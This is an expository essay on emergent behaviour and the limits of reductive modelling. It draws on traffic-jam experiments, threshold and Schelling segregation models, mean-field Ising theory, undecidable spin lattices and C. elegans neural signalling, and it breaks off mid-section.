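# Emergent behaviour and systemic risk in systems of interacting agents, and the limits of reductive modelling

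## What it means for a whole to differ from the sum of its parts

Emergent behaviour is what a whole system does because its parts interact, and that the parts do not do in isolation. The usual examples are flocks, ant colonies, tornadoes, markets and nervous systems. G. H. Lewes first used the word "emergence" in this sense in 1875, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about how much it should imply. Emergence also matters in practice, because people who build or regulate large systems mostly test the parts one at a time (a bank, a driver, a piece of software) and then have to judge what many of them will do together.

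A traffic jam can move backwards even though every car in it moves forwards. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya, where students in identical small cars were asked to drive safely at about 30 km/h around a flat circular road 314 metres long. The road had no junctions, hills or lane closures. In one session with 25 cars, traffic ran smoothly. In one with 30, a cluster of stopped and nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backwards around the circuit at about 20 km/h. Cars left the front of the cluster one by one while others joined at the back, so the jam moved towards the oncoming traffic and the cars in it kept changing.

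The average gap between cars differed little between the two outcomes. Each car was about 3.9 metres long, so the gap was 8.7 metres with 25 cars and 7.3 metres with 28. Tadaki and his colleagues put the critical density between these two levels. With 28 to 30 cars they found both smooth and jammed flow, so density alone did not determine the outcome. Their estimate rests on limited data, because they left out the main sessions from the first of the two days. The drivers that day were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, even with 40 on the road. Still, an earlier trial by the same group on a 230-metre outdoor track had also produced a jam. Some traffic engineers hold that every jam can be traced to a bottleneck, but a flat ring has few features that could act as one.

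### What the simple sum leaves out

Here, an agent is anything that acts on what it perceives, such as a driver, a trading program, or a language model with tools. A population is a set of agents that interact, either directly or through something they share, such as a road or a price. The *simple sum* is the prediction made by studying each part alone and adding or averaging the results. A student driving alone on the ring can hold a steady 30 km/h, so the simple sum for thirty students is that they all circle at 30 km/h without stopping.

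A *reductive model* goes further than a simple sum by deriving the behaviour of the whole from the properties of the parts and their interactions. For traffic, it would include how a driver brakes when the gap ahead shrinks. Physicists have had such models since the 1990s, and in them smooth flow becomes unstable above a critical density. The traffic jam therefore refutes the simple sum but not the reductive model, though much loose talk about wholes and parts confuses the two.

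*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system fails because its parts are connected or alike, even when each part looks sound. An inspector who checked every car in the stadium and examined every student would have found nothing wrong.

Some wholes equal the sum of their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the philosopher William Wimsatt's conditions for this: the total stays the same when one reorders the parts, swaps them for one another, or splits the whole up and regroups it. The weight of a sack of potatoes meets these conditions, but traffic does not. There are four common reasons why a system fails to meet them.

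The simplest reason a whole can differ from the sum of its parts is that the parts respond to each other. In traffic, for example, a driver chooses a speed based on the car in front. Tests of drivers alone on the road don't show this response, so averaging their results can't reveal it.

Responses also often have thresholds. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. Suppose the thresholds in a crowd of 100 people are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which prompts the second person to join, then the third, until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 per cent had a threshold of 2 per cent instead, the first person would riot alone. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51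 per cent, so a survey of the crowd's average readiness to riot would not reveal the difference.

Interactions can also create feedback, where effects act on their own causes. When one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind has less room and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it passes back down the line. On a ring, it returns in under a minute to the driver who started it. A fluctuation too small for anyone to notice can therefore bring traffic to a standstill. Similarly, each rioter in Granovetter's crowd joins because of the people who joined earlier, and gives the next person a reason to join.

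The agents' rules have been fixed so far, but they often change, and may do so in response to changes in the surrounding system. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses Norman Packard's model of evolving agents as an example. The agents search a grid for resources, following strategies that they inherit with occasional mutations. They use up the resources and collide with one another, so how well a strategy works depends largely on the mix of strategies in the population. In one version the mutation rate was itself heritable, and natural selection drove it down to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's strategy. The mutation rate rose sharply, stayed high while the population relearned how to gather resources, and then fell back. Even a careful measurement of the mutation rate before the shock would have been wrong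 for the period just after it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The whole is more than the sum of its parts" can mean that nobody could derive the whole from its parts even in principle, that one can derive it only by simulation, or that it is better explained at its own level. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level, such as those about a system's parts and their interactions. He thinks consciousness is the only clear example. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional fundamental laws that connect physical states to experience. He expects that a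 being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

Bedau is harsher, finding strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" because it involves causal powers that do not come from anything the parts do together. He also notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them about twenty-five years old. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes still defend it in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, starting from undecidability, the fact that no general method can settle certain questions about what a computation will eventually do. Bedau accepts the same mathematics but draws a milder conclusion, because each step of such a computation still follows from the step before.

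Strong emergence seems a poor explanation of why crowds, markets and computer programs surprise observers, who have usually only studied the parts separately. C. D. Broad, who gave the idea of strong emergence its classic form in 1925, guarded against this confusion. His test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is whether one could deduce the whole from complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes". The last four words matter because watching a driver in a different traffic stream is far more informative than watching a driver alone.

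Bedau defines *weak emergence* for systems whose parts change from moment to moment according to a rule. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions (the starting arrangement and anything that later enters from outside), but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell on a grid is either alive or dead, and only two rules govern how it changes. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing and scattering smaller patterns for 1,103 steps, then settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the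 only way to find out whether it would stop growing was to run it. Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with human limits, because even someone who could calculate supernaturally fast would have to work through the steps.

Critics have pressed him on this. He concedes that he has no proof that a shortcut for the R pentomino does not exist, and says the claim rests on experience, as most scientific claims do. He also concedes that the definition lets in dull cases, perhaps even a knife's capacity to cut bread. Jessica Wilson objects that weak emergence describes what we can know and not how things are; *Strengthening Weak Emergence* is an attempt to meet that objection. For purposes of forecasting the dispute matters less than it might seem, because a forecaster without a shortcut has to run the steps whether or not a shortcut exists somewhere. (Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely,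 for anything unexpected given the rules below. Bedau's sense is more useful here, since it does not vary with who is doing the expecting.)

The remaining claim is that some behaviour is *better explained at its own level*, which can be true even if every fact about the whole follows from facts about the parts. The Nagoya jam moved backwards at about the speed of jams on real expressways, where the cars and drivers are quite different. The critical densities also agree once speed is taken into account. The critical density is about 25 cars per kilometre on an expressway where traffic flows freely at 120 km/h, and it was between 80 and 90 on the ring, where free-flowing cars travelled at about 40 km/h. A car going three times as fast needs roughly three times the room, which roughly accounts for the difference. A full record of every pedal movement in the stadium would contain this regularity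 but make it hard to see.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a well-known difficulty for explanations of this kind. If the movements of the parts are enough to cause everything that happens, the whole seems to cause nothing further. One reply is to ask what would have made a difference. If a particular student had braked half a second later, a jam would very probably have formed anyway, but if there had been 20 cars, it probably would not have. The density of cars therefore explains the jam in a way that the student's braking does not, even though the jam consists only of cars and their drivers' actions. This reply is enough for deciding how many cars to let onto a road, though it may not settle the metaphysical question of what really exists.

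### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, the physicist P. W. Anderson (1972) fully accepts reductionism, the view that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws. He rejects the converse, which he calls the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who has the laws can reconstruct the world from them. He orders the sciences from particle physics up to the social sciences, so that the things each science studies obey the laws of the one below. But he denies that this makes any science a mere application of the one below it, and gives as examples psychology's relation to biology and biology's relation to chemistry.

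Anderson's evidence is a series of molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics apply equally to the pyramid and its inverted form, so a state that lasts must be an equal mixture of the two, and ammonia does flip between them some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, although in theory it must flip eventually. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips in practice, so chemists have to treat its handedness as fixed. A crystal can take longer than the age of the universe to reverse. Physicists use the term *broken symmetry* when objects lack a symmetry that the laws governing them have, and Anderson thinks it shows how a difference of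 quantity becomes a difference of kind.

A theorist who had only the fundamental laws would have little hope of guessing which structures to look for. Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it 30 years before they managed to.

Investigators did find the answer, which suggests that the laws had contained it all along, so Anderson's argument does not support strong emergence. It concerns what investigators can do when they start from the parts. He allows that there may be no useful parallel between his molecules and the "truly complex" cases of biology and culture, except that taking a system apart is often fruitful, while building it up from its parts is "all but impossible". That was a reasonable judgement in 1972. Simulations that take little computing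 power have since made some of the building-up possible, at least where the rules are as few and as exact as those of Conway's Game of Life.

### Three ways to work

Someone who has to forecast or manage a population can draw any of three practical lessons from this.

- *Measure the parts in context, then compute the whole.* On this view the simple sum fails because it uses the wrong measurements, and better ones would repair it. Granovetter could calculate the final size of a riot once he had everyone's thresholds, and mean-field theory, which lets each part respond to the average state of all the others, can keep such calculations short.

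- *Simulate, because no shortcut exists.* If the behaviour is weakly emergent, even perfect measurements leave one with nothing to do but run the system and watch. Repeated runs can still give reliable odds: Bedau reports that most random starting grids in the Game of Life soon produce a "glider", a small pattern that crawls across the grid, although in general nobody can tell beforehand which ones will.

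- *Study and regulate the whole at its own level.* Regularities of the whole often survive a change of parts, and observation may find them long before anyone derives them. A road authority that knows the figure of 25 cars per kilometre can try to hold traffic below it without a model of a single driver.

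## Two simple models: segregated neighbourhoods and magnets

Individuals following a few rules about how to choose can produce a citywide pattern that none of them wanted. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) examined how far individual choice alone, with nobody organising it, could separate two groups of people. Schelling, an economist, did the work by hand and told readers they could check his results in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a big enough sheet of paper.

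### Schelling's board

Schelling scattered 138 counters, half of each of two kinds, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, and left the remaining third of the squares empty. Each counter stood for a resident, whose neighbours were the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. Every resident wanted at least half of those neighbours to be of the same kind. Anyone with fewer moved to the nearest empty square that met this demand, without considering what others might do next, and the moves continued until everybody was content.

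At the start, about half of the average resident's neighbours were of the same kind (53 per cent for one group, 46 for the other), and 43 residents were discontented. In one run, residents stopped moving when these shares reached about five-sixths and four-fifths. The number of residents with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. When Schelling made the moves in a different order from the same starting position, two-thirds of the residents ended up with no such neighbour.

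Simply summing the residents' preferences predicts the outcome badly here. Every resident would accept an even mix, and many layouts would provide it for everyone, such as a chequerboard or alternating diagonal lines. The residents did not find these layouts because each move changed other people's neighbourhoods. When someone leaves, neighbours of the same kind have one fewer neighbour like themselves, so some of them become discontented and leave too. The move also adds a neighbour for people of that kind in the new neighbourhood, which makes them less likely to leave.

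Segregation rises steeply with the share of like neighbours that residents demand. When two equal groups demanded about one-third, residents ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, which Schelling called slight. When they demanded one-half, the ratio was above 4:1. The common claim that the model proves a faint preference leads to total segregation overstates his findings for equal groups. Unequal groups separate more easily. When one group was half the size of the other, a demand for about one-third raised the minority's ratio of like to unlike neighbours from 1:2 to 2:1.

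Schelling also tried residents who had no objection to the other group. They wanted three of their eight neighbours to be of their own kind and did not care who filled the other squares. About 75 per cent of neighbours still ended up being of the same kind, and 38 per cent of residents had no neighbour of the other kind. An observer who saw only the final map could not tell these residents from people who insisted on being in the majority. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer motives from the collective pattern, so reasoning from the whole to its parts is difficult too.

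Another model in the same paper replaces the board with a single neighbourhood with a fixed boundary. Each person leaves if the ratio of the other group to their own exceeds their limit. In one example, 100 white and 50 black people might live there. The most tolerant in each group accept being outnumbered two to one, the median person accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accept nobody from the other group. The 25 most tolerant of each group could live together contentedly. But that mixture attracts newcomers, one group starts to predominate, and the least tolerant members of the other group leave, which worsens the ratio for those who stay. The only stable outcomes are an all-white neighbourhood and an all-black one.

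Greater tolerance can make a mixture last. If each group has 100 people, and its most tolerant members accept up to five of the other group for each of their own, a mixture of 80 from each group is stable. An all-white or all-black neighbourhood is also stable, and reaching the mixture from there would require more than a quarter of the other group to move in together, because nobody would go first alone. Schelling used this model to study neighbourhood "tipping", in which the arrival of a small minority prompts the earlier residents to start leaving. The tipping point did not have to match the typical person's tolerance in any of the cases he drew, so averages are misleading here, as they were in Granovetter's riot.

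Schelling's model does not explain how American cities became segregated. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences of income, and said that his own subject might rank third behind them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook page, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. The model still supports the more limited conclusion that strong segregation is poor evidence of strong preferences.

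### A version that algebra can solve

Schelling had to play his model out move by move. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) presents a related model that can be solved on paper. The model city consists of blocks with equal numbers of homes. The residents are all of one kind and care only about the density of their block, the share of its homes that are occupied. They like a half-full block best, and prefer a full block to an empty one.

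At each step, a resident and a vacant home in another block are chosen at random. The resident moves there with probability 1/(1 + e^(−G/T)), where G is the gain in the resident's own satisfaction, or utility, and T is the amount of noise in the decision. When T is small, residents almost always make moves that raise their utility and rarely make moves that lower it. The noise represents factors that the utility leaves out, such as having friends nearby.

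The solution depends on a quantity that Grauwin and colleagues call a linking function, L. It is the sum of the utilities that residents would have on arrival if each block were filled one person at a time. When somebody moves between blocks, L loses the utility that the person had in the old block and gains the utility that the person has in the new one, so it changes by exactly as much as the mover's own utility. Every self-interested move therefore raises L, and if there is little noise the city spends nearly all its time in the arrangements where L is highest. Total utility need not rise with L, because a move also affects the people in both blocks who stay put.

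A city with ten residents and two blocks of ten homes each is small enough to work through completely. Let a resident's utility be 2d when the density d of their block is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − d when it is higher.

| Residents in each block | Utility in the emptier block | Utility in the fuller block | Total utility | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
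| 3 and 7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 0 and 10 | – | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

With five residents in each block, everyone has the highest possible utility and no reason to move. Suppose one resident moves anyway, by chance, and loses 0.1, and a second follows with no change in utility. The blocks now hold three and seven residents, and each of the three remaining in the emptier block gains by leaving. The first of these three goes from 0.6 to 0.7, the next from 0.4 to 0.6, and the last from 0.2 to 0.5. Everyone now lives in one full block with a utility of 0.5, half of what they had at the start, although only the first of the five moves lowered the mover's own utility.

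Nobody will go back alone, because a single resident in the empty block would have a utility of 0.2. Leaving the even split requires L to fall by only 0.1, from 6.0 to 5.9, but returning to it requires a fall of 0.6. The same level of noise that empties the block will therefore very rarely refill it.

Larger cities behave in the same way. Grauwin and colleagues describe a city with 36 blocks of 100 homes, half of them occupied, and the same utilities as in the table. Selfish residents filled 20 blocks to an average of 90 per cent and left the other 16 empty. Grauwin and colleagues then let residents give some weight to the gains and losses that a move causes for others. A weight of one would make each resident act purely for the common good. Economists would expect the city to need that much to reach its best state, but with these utilities one-half is enough. *Dynamic models of residential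 segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen, 2009) similarly reports that, under certain conditions, a low tax on moves that harm others, or a small amount of coordination, greatly reduces segregation.

The model is a success for reduction. It derives the city's final state from how individuals choose, without a simulation, and explains why selfish choices lead there. But it needs a quantity like L to exist, which is not guaranteed. Grauwin and colleagues find one for any utility that depends only on the density of one's own block, and for two groups whose members each count only their own kind. They also ran simulations in which each resident had their own neighbourhood that overlapped with others', as on Schelling's board, and the cities went from segregated to mixed in the same way.

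### Magnets and the mean-field equation

Physicists have long worked with a similar model, the Ising model, which is the standard simple model of a magnet. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) describes Schelling's model as Ising-type, and *Schelling segregation in an open city* (2010) makes the connection exact by translating one variant into a known model of magnetic atoms. In the Ising model, each atom on a grid has a "spin" that points either up (+1) or down (−1) (Tong, *Statistical Field Theory*, 2017). Neighbouring atoms have less energy when their spins are aligned. An outside magnetic field can favour one direction, and heat flips spins at random.

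The model is easy to state but hard to solve. Tong notes that it has been solved exactly for a flat grid without an external field, but not for three dimensions. Mean-field theory avoids this difficulty by having each atom respond to the average spin of all the atoms instead of to its actual neighbours. This average, m, is +1 if all spins point up, −1 if all point down, and 0 if they are evenly split.

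The pull on any one atom is then m + h, where h is the outside bias. How strongly the atom follows that pull depends on b, the strength of alignment relative to the heat, so b is small in a hot magnet and large in a cold one. A basic rule of statistical physics makes a state less likely the more energy it has, by an exponential factor. Applied to an atom with two states, it gives

probability of up = 1/(1 + e^(−2b(m + h))).

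This is the atom's response function, which gives the probability of a particular choice depending on what the others are doing. It has the same form as the rule for moving house in the model of Grauwin and colleagues, and researchers have also applied it to populations of AI agents.

The atom's average spin is the probability of up minus the probability of down, which works out as tanh(b(m + h)). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. But every atom is in the same position, so the average spin of one atom has to equal the average of them all:

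m = tanh(b(m + h)).

Each atom reacts to the average, m, and those reactions together determine the average. A solution of the equation is a value of m that produces reactions whose average is also m.

Without an outside bias (h = 0), an isolated atom points up half the time and down half the time, so the simple sum predicts m = 0 at every temperature. The model's solutions are the values of m where the curve tanh(bm) meets the straight line m. They always meet at m = 0, where the curve has slope b and the line has slope 1. If b is below 1, the curve is flatter than the line everywhere, so they meet only at zero. If b is above 1, the curve starts out above the line but flattens because it cannot exceed 1, so it must cross the line at some positive value of m. By symmetry, there is a matching crossing at a negative value.

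The slope also determines which solutions last. Suppose the up spins have a slight majority by chance, with m = 0.01, and all the atoms repeatedly respond to the latest average. With b = 0.5, the majority halves each round and disappears. With b = 2, it doubles to 0.02, then to 0.04, and reaches 0.95 after nine rounds. It settles at about 0.96, which means that 98 per cent of the spins point up. If the down spins had started with the slight majority, m would have settled at −0.96. The equation favours neither direction, so this is a case of the broken symmetry that Anderson described.

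The change at b = 1 is a *phase transition*. Below that value m is exactly zero, and just above it m rises very fast, reaching about 0.17 at b = 1.01 and about 0.5 at b = 1.1. Someone who measured such a magnet at b = 0.8 and 0.9 would find zero both times and have no reason to expect anything else at 1.1.

Tong says that "guess" would be a better name for mean-field theory than "approximation", because it treats the energy as depending only on the average spin and ignores how the spins are arranged. On a flat grid, where each atom has four neighbours, mean-field theory correctly predicts a transition but puts it at the temperature where b is 1. The exact formula, which *Temperature-dependent criticality in random 2D Ising models* (2021) uses as its starting point, gives a b of about 1.76. Mean-field theory also predicts a transition for a single line of atoms, where no order actually appears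 at any temperature above absolute zero. It is most accurate when every part interacts with very many others, and it becomes exact for a large population in which everyone interacts equally with everyone else.

### Bias, tipping points and hysteresis

When b is below 1, an outside bias towards up leaves most spins pointing up, because the equation has a single solution and it lies on the side of the bias. When b is larger, most spins can stay down for a long time despite the bias. With b = 2 and an upward bias of h = 0.2, for example, the equation has a solution at m = −0.87, where only about 6 per cent of the spins point up. The bias pushes each atom up with a strength of 0.2, while the other atoms pull it down with a strength of 0.87. The downward pull is stronger, so most atoms stay down, which in turn maintains the pull.

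The model has two other solutions at the same bias. One is at m = 0.98, where nearly all spins point up, and the other is in between, at m = −0.43, which marks the boundary. If a push raised the share of up spins from 6 per cent to more than 29 per cent, nearly all the others would flip up too, but the effect of a smaller push would fade away.

As the bias grows, the opposed state weakens and finally disappears. Solving the equation for the bias gives h = artanh(m)/b − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For negative m, this expression has a maximum at m = −√(1 − 1/b), and no opposed state exists at any stronger bias. For b = 2, the maximum is h = 0.27, at m = −0.71. *Chains of Mean Field Models* (Hassani, Macris and Urbanke, 2011) traces the whole curve. It calls the opposed state "metastable", meaning that it persists although another state has lower energy, and calls the point where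 it ends the "spinodal point".

This is a tipping point, a value at which a small further change moves the whole system to a different state. As the bias rises from 0 to 0.26, the share of up spins increases from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent, but a further rise of 0.01 takes it to 99 per cent. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have missed nearly all of the change.

If h falls back to 0.2, the spins stay up because they now hold each other in that direction, and the average is still 0.96 at h = 0. The spins turn down again only when the bias reaches −0.27. Between −0.27 and +0.27, the system can be in either of two states at the same bias, depending on its past. This dependence is called *hysteresis*, and a graph of the average against a bias that slowly rises and falls is a closed loop. Schelling expected something similar of cities. He wrote that even completely ending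 economic differences between the groups might not bring down the segregated system that those differences had already created.

The opposed state survives because the atoms flip one or a few at a time. *Temperature-dependent criticality in random 2D Ising models* points out that if a simulated magnet could switch to any arrangement in a single step, it would leave the opposed state at once and there would be no loop. Schelling's all-white neighbourhood persists for the same reason, since a quarter of the other group could change it by arriving together but no single family can. In a finite population, chance will eventually produce a large enough push. But where everyone responds to everyone, the expected wait grows so fast with population size that in a large population such a push may never matter in practice.

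A loop can appear even without two lasting states. *Specific heat of the driven Curie-Weiss model* (2024) studies the mean-field magnet under a bias that swings back and forth, and finds a loop even at an alignment strength of 0.85, where the equation has only one solution for each bias. The loop appears because the average lags behind the bias, and it widens if the bias swings faster. Changing the bias more slowly distinguishes the two cases, because a loop caused by lag shrinks away while one caused by two lasting states remains.

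### Why the details often drop out

Crude models like these can be useful even though real magnets, gases and cities differ from them in many ways. Part of the reason is *universality*, the fact that very different systems behave identically close to certain phase transitions. As a liquid and its vapour approach the critical temperature, above which there is no difference between them, the heat needed to warm the substance by one degree grows without limit, in proportion to the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power −0.11. Tong reports that this exponent is the same for all gases and for a certain class of magnets, although gas molecules and magnetic atoms have almost nothing in common.

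The explanation comes from the renormalisation group, a method developed in the 1970s. The method groups the spins in a grid into blocks of nine and replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of the nine do. This produces a coarser grid, with somewhat different rules for how neighbours affect each other, and the procedure is then repeated on that grid. At a critical point, the grid has patches of aligned spins of every size, so it looks much the same however many times it is coarsened. Most details of the original rules have less effect at each round and eventually have none. Only a few features keep their effect, including the number of dimensions and the symmetries of the parts, such as whether up and down are equivalent. Systems that share these features have the same exponents.

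Universality is a good reason to model the whole at its own level. If most facts about the parts don't affect the result, measuring them is a waste of time, and a simple model with the right symmetry can give better answers than a detailed one with the wrong interactions. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) adds that if we can predict how a system will develop from large-scale quantities alone, we can also describe the causes of that development at the same level. However, universality does not show that the whole is independent of its parts in any stronger sense, because the renormalisation group starts from the rules for the parts and is used to identify which of them matter.

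*The Ising model in our dimension and our times* (2022) suggests that people took millennia to discover what matter consists of partly because a great many microscopic systems look alike on a large scale, which makes it hard to infer the small-scale details from large-scale behaviour. Schelling made much the same point when he warned about inferring people's motives from maps of segregated neighbourhoods.

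Universality holds only close to critical points, where the change is continuous, and not at a sudden jump like the one at h = 0.27. It fixes the exponents but not the temperature at which the transition happens, which is about 374°C for water and 770°C for the loss of magnetism in iron. That temperature depends on the details that do not affect the exponents, and it is often the number that matters most to anyone who has to manage a system. A simple model can also get the exponents wrong. Mean-field theory makes m grow as the square root of the distance from the transition, and the lecture notes *Phase transitions* describe its exponents as "wrong" because real magnets do not follow them. Whether crowds or markets fall into such classes at all has to be tested by measurement and should not be assumed from the physics.

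### Lattices whose behaviour nobody can compute in general

So far, a model of the parts has always been able to recover the whole, at least approximately. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) prove that this is impossible in general for some magnets of the Ising type. They consider infinite flat grids in which one block of spins repeats. The interactions within and between neighbouring blocks are known, and an outside field fixes the spins along one edge. They study the ground state, which is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy.

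Their proof turns the grid into a computer. They design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation. When the spins on the top edge are fixed as the input, those on the bottom edge give the output. They fit these blocks together so that each layer of the grid is one time step of a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. The outside field sets the starting pattern, and the ground state then contains every later step of the automaton. Some automata can carry out any computation, and no general method can answer most questions about what these automata eventually do.

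This matters more if it affects the grid's large-scale properties as well as its fine detail, so Gu and colleagues add "magnifier" blocks, whose spins all point one way if a certain cell is alive and the other way if it is dead. When these blocks are large enough, the grid's magnetisation (its average spin) depends almost entirely on the share of cells that are alive over all time. That share is undecidable, so the magnetisation is too. The same method applies to the correlations between distant spins. They also infer that, for any such property, at least one particular grid has a value that nobody can prove from its interactions.

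Gu and colleagues take this as support for Anderson's view that a complete theory of the parts would still leave the large-scale laws to be discovered. Their result is a theorem, so it is firmer than his examples, but its scope is limited. It shows that no single method works for every grid of this type, and they agree that many such grids are soluble. The grids in the proof are also highly contrived, and the theorem does not establish whether any grid that matters to physicists is insoluble. Gu and colleagues do raise the possibility that insolubility may be why nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model.

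An obvious objection is that real systems are finite, and a computer could in principle list every arrangement of a finite grid and pick the one with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would consider any finite system computable, but argue that physicists need infinite systems to understand finite ones, because concepts such as the phase transition are exact only in an infinite system. The magnet above, for example, has a perfectly sharp threshold at b = 1 only if the number of atoms is infinite.

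But physicists rely on the infinite magnet because large finite magnets behave almost like it. In the undecidable grids, the average may depend on what happens only after an enormous number of layers, and no general method can determine how large a finite piece must be to resemble the whole. The proof therefore applies to cases where the infinite system is not a reliable guide to finite ones. For a finite magnet, or a finite crowd, the obstacle is the amount of calculation. Even a grid of ten by ten spins has about 10^30 arrangements, too many to list. Physicists instead simulate a sample of them or use an approximation such as the mean-field equation, which usually works well for ordinary magnets.

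## Nervous systems: what knowing the neurons does and does not tell us

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, traced from thousands of electron-microscope images. The neurons and most of their connections are nearly the same in every worm, so the map describes the species as a whole. But forty years later, nobody has derived the worm's behaviour from the map alone.

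The obstacle here is that the map shows where neurons touch but leaves out much of what passes between them. Unlike with large magnets, calculation is not the problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the early map, among the neurons of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. It also suggests that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

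### What the worm's wiring leaves out

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the map by switching neurons on one at a time. They engineered worms whose neurons fire under purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a beam at a single neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head. Their data from 113 worms cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

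A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so a single connection is not enough to predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses, the contact points through which one neuron signals to another, and inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predictions fitted the measurements worse than if the researchers had assumed the same average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons did not respond to each other, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

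One reason is that knowing two neurons are in contact does not tell us how one affects the other. The neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but overall it excites AIY because it also releases others. To see how much this mattered, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

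Some signals do not travel through the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet several neurons responded strongly when it fired, including three types for which the simulation predicted no response. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and about as fast as other pairs do. Neuroscientists had known neuropeptides mainly as a slow influence on how excitable neurons are.

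The mutants' signals matched the wiring better than those of normal worms did, but the match was still poor, so neuropeptides are only part of the explanation. The same pair of neurons also responded differently on different occasions, sometimes with the opposite sign, perhaps because the animal's internal state had changed. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may rest on wrong assumptions, and their engineered worms crawled at a small fraction of the normal speed. However, the connected pairs that did not respond and the effects of RID are discrepancies visible without the simulation.

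None of this suggests strong emergence, because the simulation lacked some of the interactions between neurons. Randi and colleagues predicted the activity of unstimulated worms better from measurements of how each neuron affects the others in a working nervous system than from the wiring.

Other researchers are filling in what the map lacks. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of the "wireless" signals, based on which neurons make which neuropeptides and which have the receptors for them. This network is densely connected, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the core neurons that control crawling. Without any stimulus, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement over reversal. Both studies are useful, but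 they are still far from deriving the worm's behaviour from its neurons.

### Different circuits, the same rhythm

Even a complete list of a circuit's properties can be hard to interpret. In lobsters and crabs, a small cluster of neurons drives the muscles of the pylorus, part of the stomach, in a repeating pattern of three bursts. Pacemaker neurons fire first and silence the others. When the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP rebounds and fires, followed by the PY neurons, and then the pacemakers start again. Biologists know which neurons connect to which and can easily measure the output.

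Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible combinations.

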